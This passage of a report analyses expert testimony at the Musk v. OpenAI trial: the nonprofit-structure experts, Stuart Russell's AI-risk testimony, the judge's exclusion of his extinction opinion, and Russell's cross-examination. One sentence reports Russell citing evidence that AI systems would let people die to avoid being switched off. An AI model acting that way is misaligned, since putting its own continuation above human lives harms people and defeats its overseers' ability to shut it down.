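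Hemel's examples were more useful. In his opening statement, Musk's lawyer had compared OpenAI's for-profit to a museum gift shop and argued that the shop should not be bigger than the museum. Hemel pointed out that a museum's shop is usually part of the nonprofit, not a separate company, according to Lopatto (2026). He thought Mozilla was a better comparison. Its foundation pursues its mission through the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser and is large compared with its parent. He also mentioned a trust that runs a school for poor children in Pennsylvania and controls Hershey, the $30 billion candy company.

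Neither example quite matches OpenAI. The Mozilla Foundation owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, so no outside investors share its profits. Hershey is closer, because it has outside investors and the trust holds a minority of the shares but most of the votes. But the school benefits from the money Hershey makes selling chocolate, and nobody expects the company to put the school's mission ahead of its shareholders when it designs a product. OpenAI's for-profit is supposed to carry out the nonprofit's mission while earning a return for Microsoft and others, and the conflict between those aims was at the center of Musk's case.

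Coates criticized Schizer directly, saying that some of his opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them and that he could not understand how Schizer had reached one of his conclusions. He was just as dismissive of a chart that Musk's lawyers had shown the jury. Coates thought the nonprofit had "benefitted enormously" from the for-profit, and that without outside investors it would have owned "a much larger share of a much smaller pie." Lopatto reports that he preferred 30% of $200 billion, but those figures were probably mixed up, since $200 billion was the estimated value of the nonprofit's stake, not of the whole company.

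Musk's lawyers questioned Coates about his pay. Coates had also worked as an expert on several cases involving Twitter. In one of them, over Musk's attempt to get out of buying the company, OpenAI's lawyers had opposed Musk. Neither his pay nor his earlier work rebuts his criticism that Schizer had no numbers.

Dudney traced Musk's donations and testified that OpenAI had spent all of them on the nonprofit's mission. The testimony was a strong answer to any suggestion that someone had pocketed the money, but a weaker one to Musk's broader theory that the defendants had used what the donations built to make themselves and investors rich.

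### Structure and conduct

Schizer and Coates contradicted each other about whether the nonprofit got a fair deal, but they compared the deals with different alternatives. Coates argued that the nonprofit did better than it would have if OpenAI had taken no outside money. He is probably right, because building large AI models costs billions of dollars. Schizer argued that a more careful board could have taken the money on better terms. Testing that would require an estimate of what Microsoft would have agreed to in 2023. Musk had the burden of proof, and Schizer was poorly placed to provide that estimate because he could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer's complaint that the directors never properly evaluated the deals is harder to dismiss, because the nonprofit could have ended up with $200 billion even if its board was careless.

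On much of the rest, the two sides addressed different questions. Hemel spoke mainly about how many charities have for-profit affiliates, how large those affiliates are and who controls them. In the press accounts, Schizer did not deny that a charity may own a large business. Musk's lawyer made the gift shop comparison in the opening statement, so Hemel's best moment, his rebuttal of that comparison, answered the lawyer more than Schizer.

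Schizer spoke mainly about conduct, such as whether Altman skipped a safety review or misled the board. OpenAI had to respond with witnesses who had been there, or by persuading jurors that the assumptions Molo gave Schizer were false, because statistics about other charities couldn't show what happened at OpenAI.

The two approaches came closest on control. Hemel testified that most of the nonprofits he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its own. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and fired Altman, but within a week he was back and directors who had voted against him were leaving. Hemel may well be right about the board's formal powers, but Schizer could also be right to ask whether its directors could use them.

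## Stuart Russell and Somesh Jha on the risks of AI

Musk called Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, to tell the jury why AI is dangerous. Russell has studied AI for nearly fifty years. He co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a widely used textbook, and co-founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported his February warning that the race between companies could end in human extinction.

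Russell was the only expert witness to speak directly about AI technology, according to poweredbyai.app's *Elon Musk’s only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI began as a charity focused on safety and strayed from that purpose to pursue money. If AI is dangerous, it matters more whether a company keeps its promise to put safety before profit.

### Russell's opinions and OpenAI's objections

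Russell summarized his report in four opinions, which Gonzalez Rogers quoted in her March order:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it carries substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction.
- AI companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the safety risks.
- If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic.

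OpenAI asked the judge to exclude all four. Its lawyers called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "dystopian" and "alarmist," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a civil society group that OpenAI had subpoenaed in the same lawsuit, accused the company of hypocrisy. In 2023, Altman and Russell both signed a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

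That doesn't answer the motion, because a company can believe in a danger and still object that an expert has no reliable way to measure it. The group's point about relevance was better. OpenAI's lawyers said that a race at the expense of safety had nothing to do with the case, but OpenAI had written in its charter that late-stage AGI development could turn into such a race. Musk was suing over OpenAI's mission, so the company's account of what could endanger that mission was hard to call irrelevant.

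At the hearing on March 13, OpenAI accepted Russell's academic credentials but said his opinions were only personal views. When Gonzalez Rogers indicated she would probably let him testify, OpenAI's lawyer asked her to at least exclude his views on extinction. The lawyer said Russell had put the risk at 1% to 3% a year over ten years with no scientific basis, and that jurors might start to worry about themselves and their families, Local News Matters reported. Musk's side replied that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that the risk existed.

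Russell had discussed those estimates in his deposition on December 2, 2025, which PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes at length. He said he didn't know where the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu got his 25% estimate, other than as a best guess. He put the figures from several leading researchers and chief executives in the same range. A risk of 1% to 3% a year adds up to roughly 10% to 26% over a decade, so the yearly figure that OpenAI attacked may have been these estimates converted to an annual rate.

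Asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk, Russell said it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He thought people would accept a risk of extinction of about 1 in 100 million per year, close to the background risk from asteroids and similar threats, and that nothing the experts had said suggested AI was anywhere near that safe. Even a 1% annual risk would be a million times higher, so his conclusion would hold even if the experts' estimates were far too pessimistic. But he still needed some reason to think the risk was not tiny, and much of what he offered was other people's guesses. He also pointed to evidence that AI systems would let people die to avoid being switched off. PC Gamer took this to include experiments by the AI company Anthropic.

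### The ruling of March 25

Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified, citing his decades of research and his publications on AI safety. She rejected OpenAI's argument that his opinions were irrelevant because he had not assessed its safety practices. She reasoned that the power and risks of AI were central to Musk's theory of the case, so Russell's opinions could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She also found no unfair prejudice, given that Musk had started a for-profit AI company himself, xAI. She did not elaborate, but she may have meant that a general warning about AI companies would reflect as badly on xAI as on OpenAI.

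OpenAI objected separately to Russell's opinion about incentives, which it said rested on his "say-so" and an anonymous news article. The judge answered that his experience was enough. She cited a 2010 Ninth Circuit case against Victoria's Secret, in which the court accepted testimony based on an expert's forty years in an industry. She added that Russell had cited massive private investment in AI.

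That reasoning is a little weak. The investment shows that companies badly want to build more powerful AI, but it doesn't show how they weigh safety against speed, and Russell is a computer scientist rather than an economist. Still, the opinion was hardly controversial, and OpenAI could challenge it in cross-examination.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded the opinion about catastrophe. Musk's lawyers had confirmed at the hearing that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own. This was a problem under the hearsay rules, which generally bar a party from using statements made outside court to prove that the statements are true. An expert may use other people's work to form an opinion but may not simply pass their statements on to the jury. Gonzalez Rogers also relied on Rule 403, finding the opinion unfairly prejudicial.

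In the same order, she let Wazzan present his 50% to 75% estimate, which had no accepted method behind it either. Wazzan, however, gave the number as his own opinion, so the defendants could question him about how he reached it. Russell could not have defended Acemoglu's 25%, because he did not know where it came from.

She left some doubt about how much she had excluded. She wrote that the opinion was too prejudicial "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities," which suggests that Russell could still have warned of a catastrophe without giving numbers. But she granted OpenAI's motion as to the entire opinion.

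### The argument over extinction on April 30

Musk's lawyers expected to call Russell on Thursday, April 30. For the testimony, Steven Molo had prepared a slide that referred to the risk of a catastrophic event. OpenAI objected to it before the jurors came in that morning. Molo argued that the judge had barred only numerical estimates of that risk, The Mendocino Voice reported. She disagreed and told him that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all.

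Molo said it was ironic for a company that claimed to care about AI safety to keep this from the jury. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that Musk's side told the judge, "We all could die as the result of artificial intelligence." When Molo insisted that the risk was real, the judge said she believed that he believed it. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, reports that she replied that Musk, despite his talk of danger, was building a company "in the exact same space." She added that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands." She said a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity, but that this trial was not about that question.

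Molo's reading of the March order was reasonable. Removing the numbers would have dealt with the hearsay problem, since Russell could have given his own view that a catastrophe was possible, but frightened jurors might still have punished OpenAI for a danger that the whole industry shares. The judge's remark about xAI is a less convincing reason for exclusion, because Musk's choice of business has no bearing on whether AI could kill people. That choice did matter to fairness, because if jurors had heard about extinction, OpenAI would have had a strong argument for telling them how Musk's own company handled safety.

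A day earlier, the judge had ruled that jurors would not hear about the safety of specific products, though she allowed limited questions about whether the profit motive affects safety. The ruling protected Musk by keeping out the worst episodes involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had called itself "MechaHitler." In her March order, she had let either side ask her to reconsider a ruling if the other opened the door to an excluded subject, so Musk could have lost that protection by continuing to raise extinction.

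Jurors did hear about extinction from Musk, who had testified that AI could cure diseases and make everyone wealthy but "could also kill everyone," according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Somewhat oddly, he could mention the danger as part of his reason for founding OpenAI, but the computer scientist he had hired to explain it could not.

### Russell's testimony

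The judge sent the jury home early on April 30, so Russell testified on Monday, May 4. Musk's lawyers had 30 minutes to question him and began with the benefits of AI. Russell mentioned AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structures of proteins, and called Waymo's self-driving cars "extremely safe," according to AIChief's *Stuart Russell is here to tell us about AI*, which republished a post from The Verge.

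He then described harms to individuals, saying that algorithmic discrimination was "much more widespread" than people expect and that AI could reinforce delusions, such as a belief that Vladimir Putin is an alien. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* also lists misinformation and emotional attachments that lead some chatbot users into psychosis.

Russell had more trouble testifying about harms to society. When he said that computer science students were already struggling to find work and that he expected job losses to accelerate, OpenAI's lawyer objected that this was speculation, and the judge told Musk's lawyer to move on. When Musk's lawyer asked about jobs again, the judge sustained another objection. Russell then described how criminals could use AI in cyberattacks and mentioned Mythos, an Anthropic model, but OpenAI had that struck from the record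 as outside the scope of his testimony. By then he had used 20 of his 30 minutes, and almost none of his testimony had concerned OpenAI, according to *Individual vs. systemic risk* (2026), another post from The Verge's coverage.

His testimony about competition was more useful to Musk. Russell said whichever company developed AGI first would have "a very big advantage" and a growing lead. He called the "winner take all" struggle a threat to humanity in itself. In remarks quoted by AIChief's *Sure is lucky that mentions of Grok’s safety issues got limited*, he said each company feels it has to be in the race, so "they can't stop and solve the safety problem," even if some employees would like to. He concluded that pursuing AGI was in tension with keeping it safe.

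This came closest to Musk's theory, because a charity with no investors to satisfy might find it easier to slow down. But it also helped OpenAI, because if every company faces the same pressure, a less careful competitor could have reached AGI first if OpenAI had slowed down. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) compares Russell's account to a report by RAND, a research organization, that modeled competition over AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by speeding up whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down. RAND proposed that competitors coordinate, which a single nonprofit cannot bring about by keeping its promises. Musk had also wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google, which meant joining the race.

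### The cross-examination

OpenAI's most effective questions were about open-source AI, models that anyone can download and modify. One of Musk's complaints was that OpenAI had betrayed its mission by keeping its models closed. Russell, who had warned the US Senate about open-source AI, agreed under questioning that releasing unsafe systems this way would "dramatically increase the risks." He said open-source release can make safety guardrails easier to remove and requires "additional and very stringent safety measures," according to AIChief's *Oh now we have some meat*.

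Musk's own expert told the jury that safety-first development and open research can conflict, but in April Musk had asked the judge to order both. He could answer that he wanted OpenAI to release only safe systems. Musk had also admitted on the stand that xAI had not open-sourced its latest models.

In eWeek's view, the cross-examination also narrowed the legal relevance of Russell's testimony. His role was to describe pressures across the industry, not to review OpenAI's corporate documents in detail or assess its internal safety policies.

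### Russell's fee

The best-supported figure for Russell's fee is $5,000 an hour, from an Associated Press report that both SecurityWeek and Jamaica Gleaner (2026) ran. AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, copied from The Verge, gives $4,000 an hour for his first 40 hours of work with Musk's team and $1,500 after that. Both accounts could be right, because experts often charge more for testimony than for preparation, and the Associated Press gave its figure when describing his testimony. Either way, Russell's top rate was more than twice what Schizer or Hemel charged.

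### Whether the testimony helped the jury

The Verge's reporter wrote during Russell's testimony that she did not understand its relevance, and after he left the stand she still could not see how he had helped Musk, according to AIChief's *We're done with Russell*. eWeek wrote that Russell had given jurors a serious framework for thinking about competition over AGI, but that Musk still had to connect these concerns to particular decisions by OpenAI.

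The case for hearing Russell is that jurors could not judge a promise about AI safety without knowing why anyone would want one. Someone who thought of ChatGPT as a writing aid, for example, might have heard Rosie Campbell's testimony about a skipped safety review as a complaint about paperwork. Gonzalez Rogers accepted a version of this argument in March, and it justified giving jurors some background on AI.

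But OpenAI did not really dispute that background. Brockman testified that he regarded the technology as "transformative" and bigger than any corporation, and Altman had signed the statement on extinction. The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised Musk, whether it had kept its word and when he found out. Russell addressed none of these questions. An expert who had compared OpenAI's safety testing with its public commitments would have been more useful, although OpenAI would have had much more to attack.

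### Somesh Jha's rebuttal

OpenAI had its own computer scientist, Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. According to Compass Lexecon, he wrote a rebuttal report on AI safety risks and testified in a deposition. Compass Lexecon does not describe his conclusions, so it is unclear whether he thought Russell had exaggerated the risks or only that Russell's evidence for them was weak.

Jha does not appear to have testified at trial. Compass Lexecon mentions trial testimony for Hemel but not for Jha, and Local News Matters reported that the three experts OpenAI called on the last day were there to respond to Schizer. OpenAI had little reason to call Jha. The judge had already excluded the opinion OpenAI most wanted kept out, and the cross-examination had produced a useful answer about open-source AI. His testimony would have used some of OpenAI's limited time and reminded jurors of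 the dangers of its products.
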